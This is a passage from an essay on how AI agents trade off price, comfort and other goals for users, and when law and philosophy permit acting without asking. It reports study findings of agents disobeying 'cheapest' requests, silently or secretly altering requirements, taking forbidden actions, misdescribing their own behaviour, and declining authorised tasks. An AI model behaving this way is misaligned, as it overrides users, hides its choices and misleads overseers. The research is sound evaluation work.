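Some models had no usable rate. Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B and two 8B versions of Llama 3 picked the first option 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever orders the listings decides the trade-off for their users. These are all small models, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Gemma3 1B and Phi-2 did not default to the first listing, but price hardly affected their choices.

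The models also showed preferences that no user had mentioned. Of the 23 that did not simply follow the order of the list, 11 preferred rooms at each of the five large hotel chains to comparable rooms at independent hotels. Chain hotels often have good locations, and the number fell to seven when Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood. GPT-5.4 still favoured the Wyndham chain after this adjustment.

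Human travellers seem to pay much less for higher ratings than AI models do. According to Kireyev, studies of posted hotel prices find that one point on a ten-point scale is worth roughly $2 to $22 for a $250 room. Estimates from actual bookings range from zero to about $30, or $61 when summed across several booking sites. The median model's rate was $269 per point, and even the lowest, $68, was above this range. The comparison is rough, because the studies measured different things and nobody has given Kireyev's own tasks to people. In one study of tourists, 28% of the sample barely responded to price, so a high rate could suit some users, though probably not most.

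The dollar figures also depend on how the question is posed. When Kireyev let Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before answering, the value it placed on a rating point fell from $1,020 to $147. Adding one sentence that told the model to book for a value-conscious client made all six models in the retest pay more for quality, with Gemma2 9B going from $70 to $215 per rating point. Someone who called herself value-conscious would probably expect the model to pay less for it. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same under these changes, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The size of the spread also depends on the formula. It would be about 31-fold if price entered in plain dollars, which fits roughly half the models better.

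Kireyev also notes that the tests cover only hotels in New York, that the retests with other prompts cover only six models, and that no model searched the web or talked with a user. Many of the 28 models are small or old, and even GPT-5.4 predates GPT-6-Astra, which Li and colleagues tested on when to ask.

### Agents that can tell who is rich

A personal agent usually knows more about its user than Kireyev's models did. *Et Tu, Brute?* tested what happens to an agent's recommendations when it can look up the user's profile or read their inbox. The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five binary attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In the inbox version, rich and poor Alexes have tax emails with the same subject line, but a rich Alex's email lists $847,000 in capital gains and a poor Alex's lists $31,400 in wages.

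Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science. Each time, the agent chose five options from the same 200 at the same prices. Over about 325,000 runs, the researchers compared the average price of the five for richer and poorer users who had made the same request. This table shows the differences when the agent could look up the whole profile, averaged over several kinds of request:

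| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | no reliable figure |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain where they gave usable answers. There is no figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash on doctoral programmes because it too often recommended programmes that were not on the list. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, showed almost no effect, but it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of runs. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs but made little use of them when choosing flights.

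Financial information drove most of the difference. When the researchers blocked it, the gap in flight prices fell to $17 or less for every model. Blocking information about the user's job, health or neighbourhood mostly left the gap in place or widened it. Agents with no profile could still infer the user's wealth from emails. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a gap of $248 in flight prices when it could open only two emails, and $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. When it was limited to two emails, it nearly always opened the two about money, and the researchers suspect that reading more emails dilutes their effect.

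The weight a model gives a user's comfort by default can change with context. The same model can give comfort more weight for a user with a portfolio than for one it knows nothing about, and a different weight again after reading eight more emails.

### When a higher price is a worse deal

None of this clearly hurts the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* concedes that richer people may want the better cabin and poorer people may want to hear about fares they can afford. That seems right, because a dollar usually matters less to someone who has many. An agent that traded money against comfort at the same rate for everyone would be wrong for some users. If a user says only "find me a flight", her finances are evidence about what she would choose. How good that evidence is determines whether an agent acting on it chooses as she would have.

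We can't tell whether the agents guessed well without knowing what real people with these finances would have picked, and these users were invented. But the price differences give some reason to doubt that they did. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, agents with access to private information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for richer users and $51 less for poorer ones. For insurance, the average was $172 higher for richer users and $14 lower for poorer ones, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. If the agents were only fitting the price to the person, poorer users might have expected to save more.

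The paper also objects on privacy grounds. Someone who lets an agent sort her email hasn't agreed to let her pension statement affect which plane ticket it picks, even if she likes the ticket. On that view, the agent makes two trade-offs she didn't ask for, because it also gives up some of her privacy to make a better guess.

The case against the agent is much stronger when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to richer users and $128 to poorer ones. An agent that followed the instruction would have recommended the same five cheapest flights to both groups, with no difference in average price. Even if the agent judged a user's tastes correctly, it disobeyed her instruction. Few of its recommendations included any mention that it had weighed something against cost.

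Newer and larger models did better here, but GPT-5 still had a gap of $21 and Claude Opus 4.8 a gap of $20. Opus had the largest gap of any model when the researchers averaged over every kind of request. The researchers suspect that a model with a profile of the user may interpret "cheapest" as cheapest for someone like her.

When the user asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who wants to save money may therefore do better to state a maximum price than to use an adjective such as "cheap".

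### Which requirement gives way

Default preferences also matter when a user has stated plenty of wishes but can't have them all. Suppose the conference-goer wants four stars, a Times Square address, free cancellation and a price under $200, but no room offers all four and she hasn't said which matters least to her. The agent could drop the price limit and spend more of her money, or drop free cancellation and leave her with the risk that the conference moves.

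In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) built 122 such problems from a catalogue of cars. Each simulated buyer has a hidden weight for each requirement and a short personal description that hints at the weights. No car meets all the requirements, so the agent has to talk to the buyer, work out which requirement has the lowest weight, drop it and recommend a car. Kurmaz tried several methods with three small and now old models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

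One method used a program to find any change that would make the search succeed. It always produced a car, but it dropped the requirement the buyer cared about least in only 0% to 22% of cases, depending on the model and the type of problem. When the model instead read the whole conversation and gave every requirement a weight, it dropped the least important one in 23% to 66% of cases, and it beat the first method with every model and problem type. Extra training raised Qwen3-8B's score with this second method from 40% to 56% on a small set of new problems.

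Agents also lost requirements by accident. No car in the catalogue met every requirement, yet in up to 45% of conversations, depending on the model and method, the search returned a car before the agent had chosen to drop any of them. The agent had failed to record a requirement correctly, so the conflict never appeared. The buyer then gives up something she asked for, just as if the agent had left it out of the objective from the start.

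The order of the text can matter too. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with contradictory demands, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The models were more likely to follow the later demand. A user who adds an afterthought may want it to replace what she said before, or she may just have remembered one more thing.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) found a similar effect in agents that take actions. In each of 52 scenarios, a note about the user's saved preferences contradicts a procedure written by a developer. For example, one note forbids migrating a database without the user's approval, while the procedure requires migrating it at once. These conflicts between user and developer lie outside the trade-offs considered here, but they show how models settle contradictions without being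 told which side takes priority. On questions of fact and procedure, all three models tested followed the developer more often when the developer's text was closer to the task. On questions of format, two models followed the developer less often when the text was closer, and the third showed no change.

A general rule about priorities can also have effects its writer didn't intend. GPT-OSS-20B at first carried out forbidden actions in 28% of the scenarios about permission. After Pandey added a sentence that gave the developer's text precedence but didn't mention safety, the rate rose to 90%.

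### How often agents mention the conflict

A user who learns that her wishes conflict can choose between them herself. Models can often detect such conflicts when asked, but they often don't mention them otherwise. When He and colleagues asked directly whether an instruction contained a contradiction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o 85% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. When given instructions with one or two contradictions and no such question, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it mentioned the problem in only 45% of cases, asking the user what to do in 36% and telling the user how it had resolved the conflict in 9%.

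Telling the models to look for contradictions and ask about them helped, but it also led to unnecessary questions. GPT-4o then asked in 96% of cases with a contradiction and 40% of cases without one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 82% and 28%. These rates may not apply to current agents that spend money, because most of the models are from 2024 and a badly written email does less harm than a wrong purchase.

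In 887 of Pandey's 1,383 runs, the model settled the conflict by calling a tool, for example to deploy a program, and in 876 of those (98.8%) it produced no text at all. Across all runs, including those without a tool call, the models disclosed nothing about the conflict 89% of the time. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, none of them at the frontier. Each run consisted of a single response, so a model that called the tool had no later turn in which to explain. An agent in ordinary use would often write a message after acting, and this test doesn't show what that message would contain. It does show that an action can take effect before the user has read anything about it. Pandey suggests using other software to look for conflicts before the model acts, instead of relying on the model to report them.

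Evidence on newer models comes from Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*. They ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and another model labelled what each agent did. When the user's requirements could not all be satisfied, it chose among four labels:

- the agent says that the request is impossible and offers nothing else;
- it explains the conflict and offers an alternative that would work;
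- it silently changes the request;
- it appears to satisfy everything but has secretly broken or altered a requirement.

Across the 14 models for which Song and colleagues give an average, agents explained the conflict and offered an alternative in 42.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did so in 75% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 70%, compared with 44% for Qwen 3.7 Max, 17% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 9% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other 57% includes cases where the agent openly said the request was impossible, so the share of silent or disguised changes must be somewhat lower. Song and colleagues found these changes more often in Qwen models and especially in Google's.

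On a sample of tasks covering all 23 kinds of behaviour in the study, the labelling model matched the majority of three human readers 84% of the time, and the readers often disagreed with each other. Labelling mistakes alone are still unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Agents also often don't tell users what they have assumed. When information was missing, the 14 models proceeded and stated their assumptions in about 36% of cases on average. In other cases they asked, left something out, or treated a guess as settled. Song and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that assumes the user has a car. Someone who relies on buses might discover this only after booking a place to stay. Such a plan may save money on the room but add hours of travel, without either the agent or the user having compared the two.

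These tests are stronger evidence that agents differ and often don't mention their trade-offs than that users are worse off as a result. In most of them, no real person had to live with the result. Kurmaz comes closest to measuring a loss, because each buyer has a requirement that the agent ought to drop, but Kurmaz invented the buyers and their weights. Kireyev's models bought rooms for no specific user. A trial could separate welcome guesses from bad ones by asking real users afterwards whether they would have made the same trade-off.

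Asking the agents how they behave is a poor substitute for such tests. Song and colleagues gave the 14 models a questionnaire about how they typically behave and repeated each question ten times. When asked about conflicting requirements, every model answered every time that it explains the conflict and offers an alternative. GPT-OSS-120B gave this answer too, although it did this in only 9% of cases when tested.

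## When an agent may make the exchange without asking

Whether an agent may make a choice is a separate question from whether the choice is good. Suppose a neighbour with a spare key sells a woman's old camera for $1,200, more than any dealer would have paid. She may admit that the price was excellent and still be angry, because the camera was hers to sell or keep. If the conference-goer would rather have saved the $133, the $281 room was the wrong one for her, but the agent had permission to book it because she had asked for a room under $300.

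The law of agency has detailed rules about this kind of permission. The main American summary of them is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts widely treat as authoritative although no legislature enacted it. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

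Whether an AI system can be an agent in this sense is unsettled. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it can't yet, partly because the model's trainer, its host, the developer and the user all shape what it does, and partly because liability doesn't deter a program. Greenwood (2026) finds in *Loyal Agent Evals* that existing law doesn't settle whether such systems owe the duties of a human agent, and that the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok generally don't include those duties. Rida (2025) writes in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that in Europe the software has no legal personality, and its actions bind the user only within the authority she gave. Agency law may therefore not govern AI agents directly, but it is still a useful guide because courts have had a long time to work out what a vague instruction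 permits.

### What an instruction permits

An agent has actual authority to do something if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the user has communicated that she wants it to. Express authority covers what she has directed, and implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house. The American Law Institute explains implied authority by what people normally mean, since someone who wants a thing done presumably also wants the agent to take the necessary steps.

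Whether an agent's belief is reasonable depends on what the agent knows. If it knows what the user meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise it must read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it has notice of. An AI agent that can read a user's email may have notice of a great deal. Suppose she asks it to raise $400 by selling things she doesn't use. The agent could reasonably include a camera if it knew only that the camera had sat on a shelf for six years, but not if it had read her messages about the camera, which belonged to her late father. The better-informed agent therefore has less authority under the same instruction.

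Under the Restatement, authority also ends, even if the task is unfinished, once the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If she wanted the $400 for a car repair and the garage then cancels the bill, the agent should stop selling.

Some consequences are too serious for a general instruction to cover. A comment on § 2.02 of the Restatement, comment h, lists three types of act that a reasonable agent should take to be outside its authority, even when it has discretion:

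- crimes and torts;
- acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage;
- acts with legal consequences that are significant and separate from the transaction she directed, such as pledging her property as security for a debt.

Before taking an action of the last type, the agent should consider whether someone with the user's interests and goals would have expected it to go that far.

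In *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* (2012), Justice Abramson applied this comment for the Kentucky Supreme Court. Alma Duncan had given her daughter, Donna Ping, a power of attorney for every act "requisite and necessary", and the document mentioned property, money and medical care. After Duncan had a stroke in 2006, Ping admitted her to a nursing home and signed a stack of papers without reading them. One was an agreement to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court. Duncan died about six months later, Ping sued for negligence, and the home tried to enforce the arbitration agreement.

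The court held that Ping had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement. Despite its sweeping language, her power of attorney covered only what was reasonably necessary to manage her mother's finances and medical care, and the home would have admitted her mother without the agreement. Courts in Tennessee and Georgia had reached the opposite result where the home made arbitration a condition of admission. An agent may thus give something up when the errand requires it, but has much weaker authority to do so when the errand could go ahead anyway.

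### The hotel, the calendar and the camera

*AI Agents and the Law* gives an example similar to the hotel errand, in which a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 on a delivery that must arrive by 10 a.m. One courier charges $95 and another $75. The agent has probably acted within its authority if it picks the $95 courier because the cheaper one has been unreliable, but if it spends $150, it might have to pay the extra $50 itself. By the same reasoning, the conference-goer's agent may book either room, because choosing among suitable rooms is the task she gave it.

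The supplier call is a less clear case. An agent asked to find an hour for it this week may compare slots and send an invitation. If the week has no free hour, moving the exercise hour is plausibly incidental to that task, and more so if the user has let the agent move similar appointments before. If Friday afternoon is empty, the task doesn't require the agent to give up the exercise hour.

In the camera case, the agent has express authority to sell unused things. Authority to sell includes accepting bids, as Open Casebook explains with the example of an auctioneer selling a man's hand-painted figurines. But it is unclear whether the camera counts as unused. Selling it has none of the separate legal consequences that comment h describes, but the comment's test is still useful by analogy. Someone in her position would probably not expect the errand to include selling her father's camera.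 Nor would most people expect an agent making room on a laptop to delete old photographs when it could have cleared temporary files.

Agents can also be too cautious about using the authority they have. Greenwood gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a written contract setting out an agent's duties and a file of the user's authorisations. Another language model judged that GPT-4o-mini passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. One way it failed was by declining requests within its authority, citing concerns about authorisation that nothing in the scenario justified.

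### Telling the user, and her approval afterwards

An agent that is allowed to act without asking may still have to tell the user what it did. Cheong and colleagues summarise § 8.11 of the Restatement as a duty to keep the principal informed of facts material to the work. A saving of $133 a night seems material, so an agent that books the $281 room should mention the $148 one, preferably while the user can still cancel. An agent that moves a user's exercise hour should also say so.

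The Restatement has stricter rules for consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must disclose every material fact, and the principal must consent to either a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. Making a trade-off without asking isn't necessarily disloyal, but the rule is a good reason not to read much into a user having once clicked "allow all".

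If the agent had no authority, its act generally doesn't bind the user. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* notes an exception for apparent authority, which exists when the principal has led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A woman who lets an agent answer buyers from her own account may have done this. The buyer might then keep the camera even though she never authorised the sale.

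She can also approve the sale afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The sale then has the same effect as if she had authorized it beforehand. She must know the material facts when she approves, and she can't accept the parts of the transaction that benefit her and reject the rest.

If the user approves a deal afterward, the deal stands, but her approval is weak evidence that the agent was right not to ask. When the agent sold the camera, it didn't know that she would approve. She may also approve only because she doesn't want to go to the trouble of getting the camera back from a stranger. If a user accepts a moved exercise hour, the agent learns more, because the user could have moved it back in a few seconds.

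### Acting when nobody has given an instruction

Sometimes an agent sees a chance to help with something the user never mentioned. Suppose the conference-goer is on a flight without internet, and her agent can read her email because it manages her travel. Her building manager writes that a pipe is leaking in her flat and that a plumber can come now for $250. A collector offers $1,200 for her father's camera but needs an answer by midnight.

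Legal systems that descend from Roman law have rules for managing another's affairs without a mandate, which they call *negotiorum gestio*. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, gives repairs to a dilapidated house as one of the core Roman cases. Common-law countries have no general equivalent and grant similar remedies only in specific circumstances.

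The German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation* sets out what an uninvited helper owes the person he helps:

- He must act as her interests require, in view of her actual or presumed will (§ 677). Her presumed will is what she would have wanted, so he needs something like the substituted judgment that surrogates make for patients.
- If he should have realised that she would object to his stepping in, he must pay for any damage that results, even if he was otherwise careful (§ 678).
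- He must notify her as soon as feasible and wait for her decision, unless waiting is dangerous (§ 681).
- If he acts to ward off a danger to her, he is responsible only for deliberate harm and gross negligence (§ 680).
- He can reclaim his expenses if stepping in matched both her interests and her will (§ 683), or if she ratifies it (§ 684).

A helper may disregard the objections of the person being helped only in narrow cases, such as when that person would otherwise miss the deadline for a duty that serves the public interest (§ 679).

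Book V of the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code by European legal scholars that has no legal force, is more explicit about asking. The helper has no reasonable ground for acting if he had a reasonable opportunity to discover the wishes of the person he is helping and didn't use it, or if he should have known that she was against his acting. While he acts, he must inform her and seek her consent to further steps, as far as possible and reasonable. Afterwards he must report to her without undue delay.

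Under either set of rules, the agent could probably send the plumber. Water damage gets worse by the hour, nobody can reach her, and nearly anyone would pay $250 to stop it. Selling the camera is harder to justify. Waiting until she lands may lose the buyer, but a lost bargain doesn't seem to be the kind of danger § 681 covers. If she were on the ground, the agent could message her in seconds. Software that is always connected to its user will rarely lack a reasonable opportunity to ask, although each question takes some of the user's attention.

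These rules are stricter about honest mistakes than agency law is. An agent with an instruction has authority if its belief about the user's wishes was reasonable, even if wrong. Some scholars have proposed that an uninvited helper who was careful but misjudged the principal's interests should likewise recover his costs. According to Jansen, this has never been the law. That seems fair, because a user who gave a vague instruction could have been clearer, but someone who gave none did nothing to invite the guess.

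From the 18th century, lawyers influenced by natural law explained the institution as a fictitious contract based on the principal's presumed consent. Jansen observes that such explanations have always confined it to preventing harm, since nobody has to tolerate interference that is merely useful. That limit would allow the plumber and rule out the camera sale, however good the price. But the Roman institution was mainly about financial interests, and lawyers have also discussed it in the case of someone who buys a stamp for a collector without a mandate. Jansen criticises the European draft for taking rescue as its model and thinks it gives an unfair picture of European law, so the draft's strict duty to ask may be less typical than it looks.

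### Preventing a harm and conferring a benefit

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued on moral grounds for a similar limit in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). Her main subject was whether parents wrong their children by creating them, but she began with cases about people who already exist.

A rescuer finds an unconscious man in mortal danger and can save him only by breaking his arm. The rescuer may do so, although the man can't consent. Now suppose the man is in no danger, but breaking his arm would give him a much better memory. Most people think breaking it would be wrong, even if the better memory would benefit him more than a few weeks in a cast would harm him. Shiffrin calls such a gain a pure benefit because it improves someone's situation without preventing or removing a harm.

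In another of Shiffrin's examples, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island that he can't visit. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, taking care to avoid people. One cube breaks a stranger's arm. The stranger keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if asked. Shiffrin thinks the rich man is still accountable for the injury.

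MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* explains why it matters what counts as a harm: we tend to think people are entitled to seek compensation if and only if they have suffered one. If harm meant being worse off overall, the stranger would have no claim. On Shiffrin's account, pain and disability are harms whatever gains come with them, because they force on people a condition at odds with their will. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

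1. If we can't ask someone, we may impose a harm on them to prevent a greater one.
2. We may not impose the same harm without consent to give them a pure benefit, even a large one.
3. What separates these cases is whether the harm prevents a greater harm or confers a benefit.
4. So preventing harm can justify acts without consent that conferring a benefit can't.

The third step is the most doubtful. Nearly everyone wants to be saved from death, so the rescuer can be almost certain what the man would say. People disagree much more about whether a better memory is worth a broken arm. If the unconscious man had told his friends that he would gladly make that exchange, breaking his arm would look much less bad. Perhaps the cases differ mainly in how well we know the person's will. Shiffrin's defenders can reply that telling friends you would accept something does not give anyone permission to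 do it.

Another objection is that the second step seems too strict for small harms. A passenger who wakes a neighbour to show him the northern lights causes a little discomfort for a pure benefit, and few people would call that wrong. It is also often unclear whether a gain is a pure benefit. Gaining $400 is a pure benefit if it pays for a better holiday, but it prevents a harm if the user would otherwise lose her flat.

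If the user attaches no importance to the camera, selling it to the collector for $1,200 hardly harms her, so Shiffrin's argument gives no reason against the sale. If the camera is the thing she would save from a fire, losing it is a harm, and a good price is only a benefit. The agent would then need her consent unless the money prevented something worse, such as an eviction that night when the agent couldn't reach her. The agent has to know what the camera means to her to apply the argument, and an agent that knew that could often predict whether she would agree to the sale.

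### What the user would have said

If the important question is how well the agent knows her will, her hypothetical consent might be enough. Economists have explained uninvited help in this way. As Jansen describes their view, the law recognises a contract that the two sides would have made if high costs had not kept them from agreeing on one. For an AI agent, the argument could run as follows:

1. The agent can't ask the user before the opportunity passes.
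2. If it had asked and given her the relevant facts, she would have agreed to the exchange.
3. Doing what someone would have agreed to respects her will, even though she hasn't agreed.
4. So the agent may make the exchange.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, objected in a 1973 essay on John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He imagines that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted on Monday. Actual consent changes what others may do because the owner has given it, and until he gives it, he can refuse for a bad reason or for no reason.

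The imagined agreement may also be redundant. If the conference-goer would agree to the plumber because he will save her floor, then saving the floor seems to justify sending him, and her imagined agreement is only a sign that the reason is good.

David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He separates two concerns about autonomy: sovereignty, or having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation, or having what happens in one's life fit one's deeper commitments. Hypothetical consent can't supply sovereignty, because somebody else still made the decision. But it can matter for non-alienation, so what a person would have said can make a difference beyond how much an act benefits her. For example, two unconscious patients might gain equally from a blood transfusion, and it would still be worse to give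 it to the one whose faith forbids it.

Enoch's distinction helps separate the two emails. Somebody has to deal with the leak before the conference-goer lands, so she can't have the final say on it whatever the agent does, but the agent can at least act in a way that fits her commitments. If the agent does nothing about the camera, she keeps the final say. She may lose a good buyer, but she can still sell it later.

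The second step is also hard to establish for many trade-offs. If she has never thought about what the camera is worth, or if the camera and the money are on a par, there may be no fact about what she would have said. An agent without good evidence may also rely on its own default preference, so two versions of the same model could reach opposite conclusions about whether she would have agreed.

### Exchanges that the user can undo

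Under the civil-law rules, Shiffrin's argument and hypothetical consent, it matters whether the agent could have asked in time. Under agency law, this mostly doesn't matter if the exchange is part of the task. The conference-goer's agent may book a room without asking, even if she is easy to reach, because she gave it that choice. It would need something like an emergency to sell a camera she never mentioned.

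These approaches treat large losses differently. In agency law, a grave consequence is evidence that the instruction didn't cover the act. For Shiffrin, a serious harm can be justified only if it prevents a greater one. Under hypothetical consent, the size of the loss matters because it affects whether the user would have agreed.

None of them makes reversibility a separate condition, but most give reasons to care about it. The German duty to wait keeps a decision open until the principal can make it, and an exchange that she can easily undo also leaves the decision largely to her. But reversibility can't replace authority. In the Kentucky case, the resident, Duncan, could cancel the arbitration agreement within 30 days, and the court still held that her daughter, Ping, had no authority to sign it. Neither was likely to cancel, because Duncan had just had a stroke and Ping hadn't read the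 papers.

A simple formula shows how much reversibility can help. Let *p* be the chance that the user would have refused the exchange, *L* her loss if it stands, *r* the chance that she undoes it in time, and *c* the cost of undoing it. If the agent goes ahead, her expected loss from an unwelcome exchange is

*p* × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *rc*]

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the conference-goer would have refused the $281 room, and that booking it would then leave her $100 worse off. If the booking is non-refundable, her expected loss is 0.4 × $100 = $40. If she can cancel for free, has a 90% chance of doing so in time, and counts the trouble of rebooking as a $5 loss, her expected loss is 0.4 × (0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5) = $5.80. This assumes that the agent tells her about the cheaper room. If it doesn't, *r*, the chance that she cancels in time, is close to zero, and free cancellation barely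 reduces her expected loss.

An agent can often find a reversible way to do the same task. It can move old files to another drive instead of deleting them, or offer a supplier a provisional time. If a collector wants to buy the user's camera, a sale the agent can't reverse, it can say that the owner will reply tomorrow.

Reversible options have drawbacks too. A refundable room may cost more, so booking one is itself a small trade-off. Reversible options also give the user more to check, and people often leave an arrangement as they find it. If the agent schedules a user's exercise at dawn and the user leaves it there for ten weeks, they may have given up their old routine without deciding to.

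## Substituted judgment, or deciding as the person would

An agent that can't reach its user in time may have to work out what she would have wanted. Surrogates in medicine usually do the same, under a standard called substituted judgment, for patients who lack decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision.

In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) split the standard into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what this patient would choose in the present circumstances if she had capacity. The second is the normative claim that the surrogate ought to make that choice. Someone can answer the question and still reject the claim. For example, a son may be certain that his mother would refuse dialysis but think she should have it anyway.

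Courts first used substituted judgment for decisions about money. In the early 19th century, English courts could use the property of a person who had lost capacity only in ways that benefited that person. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) explains that this rule stopped the courts from helping close relatives in need, even when the owner would clearly have wanted to help them. In cases such as *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815), judges therefore began to consider how the owner would have wanted to use the money. American courts applied the same idea to medical treatment in the 1970s.

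### The order of standards in medicine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the orthodox order of priority:

1. If the patient left an advance directive, which is a set of instructions written before losing capacity, the surrogate follows it.
2. If there is no directive, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, based on the patient's past decisions and values.
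3. If the patient never had capacity, or nobody knows enough about her values, the surrogate chooses what is best for her.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, give two reasons for putting the directive first. It is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed and expressed, whereas any reconstruction is indirect. It is also itself a decision. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose book on deciding for others is a standard work, and who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who writes a directive has settled the matter, much as she would by signing a consent form.

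*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström 2007) notes that some writers reject this order and put substituted judgment above the directive, because a directive may no longer match what the patient would decide now. Philosophers also dispute whether earlier wishes should outrank the interests a patient has after developing dementia.

A user may leave an AI agent both kinds of guidance. Her instruction never to book overnight flights works like a directive, while her last forty bookings are only evidence of what she would decide.

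### The argument from autonomy

The usual case for substituted judgment rests on respect for autonomy:

1. People with capacity are entitled to make their own medical decisions, including ones that others think unwise.
2. A patient who loses capacity still has a claim to have her own values govern her care.
3. If she left no instructions, a surrogate can honour that claim by making the decision she would have made.
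4. Honouring the claim matters more than giving her what is generally good for patients.
5. So the surrogate should make the decision she would have made whenever he can work out what it is.

Phillips and Wendler support the second premise with the case of a patient whose Alzheimer's disease slowly gets worse. Just before she loses capacity, doctors follow her decisions even if her family objects. It would be odd if her values stopped counting the moment she could no longer assess probabilities well enough. Critics have mostly challenged the third premise. Some doubt that "the decision she would have made" exists, and others doubt that making it on her behalf furthers her autonomy.

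### Whether there is a decision she would have made

One version of the first doubt comes from reading the standard very literally. If a stroke patient had capacity, she might not have had the stroke, and then she would have no reason to take the medicine. Broström thinks a few clarifications can deal with this. The surrogate should keep the patient's actual condition fixed and imagine only that she can make the choice.

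Broström, Mats Johansson and Nielsen raised a harder problem. Imagining that the patient has capacity leaves open how much capacity she has, what she believes, what mood she is in and who else is in the room. Suppose a man would refuse a risky operation if a doctor asked him on a gloomy morning, but would accept it after an hour with his daughter. Telling a surrogate to decide as the man would have decided doesn't settle which of these decisions to follow. The surrogate could imagine the man as he was when he last had capacity, as he was at the height of his powers, as he usually behaved, or as he would be under ideal conditions.

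In a paper with Johansson, Broström favours some idealisation. The surrogate should ask what the patient would decide if he knew the relevant facts, had thought it through and wasn't under undue pressure from others. This seems reasonable, since nobody wants a surrogate to copy a patient's ignorance. But the more the surrogate idealises the patient, the less the imagined patient resembles the real one. Some of the English judges idealised the owner completely and asked what "any reasonable lunatic" would have done with the money, which required little evidence about the actual owner and made abuse easier.

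The surrogate can often avoid the problem. If the man would refuse the operation on a gloomy morning, on a cheerful one and after a long talk with his daughter, the surrogate doesn't need to know which version of him counts. An agent can likewise act without knowing a user's exact trade-off rate when every plausible rate leads to the same choice. But when the versions disagree, better evidence about the man won't help, because the surrogate already knows what he would do in each case.

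### Whether predicting a choice respects autonomy

Even a perfect prediction might not respect the patient's autonomy. Broström and Johansson check whether each of our reasons for respecting people's actual decisions also applies to hypothetical ones. Deciding for yourself develops your ability to decide, often feels good, and makes you accountable for the result. Some people also think choosing freely is valuable in itself. An unconscious patient gets none of these things when her brother correctly guesses what she would have said.

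Another reason for letting people decide is that they tend to be the best judges of their own interests. This reason may carry over better to surrogate decisions, because what a patient would have chosen is some evidence of what is good for her. But then the surrogate is using the patient's likely choice to find out her interests, and it's no longer clear that autonomy is any part of the reason for following it.

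The philosopher Daniel Brudney, whom Phillips and Wendler quote, puts the objection this way: "The will is not in the picture." This objection resembles Dworkin's complaint that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

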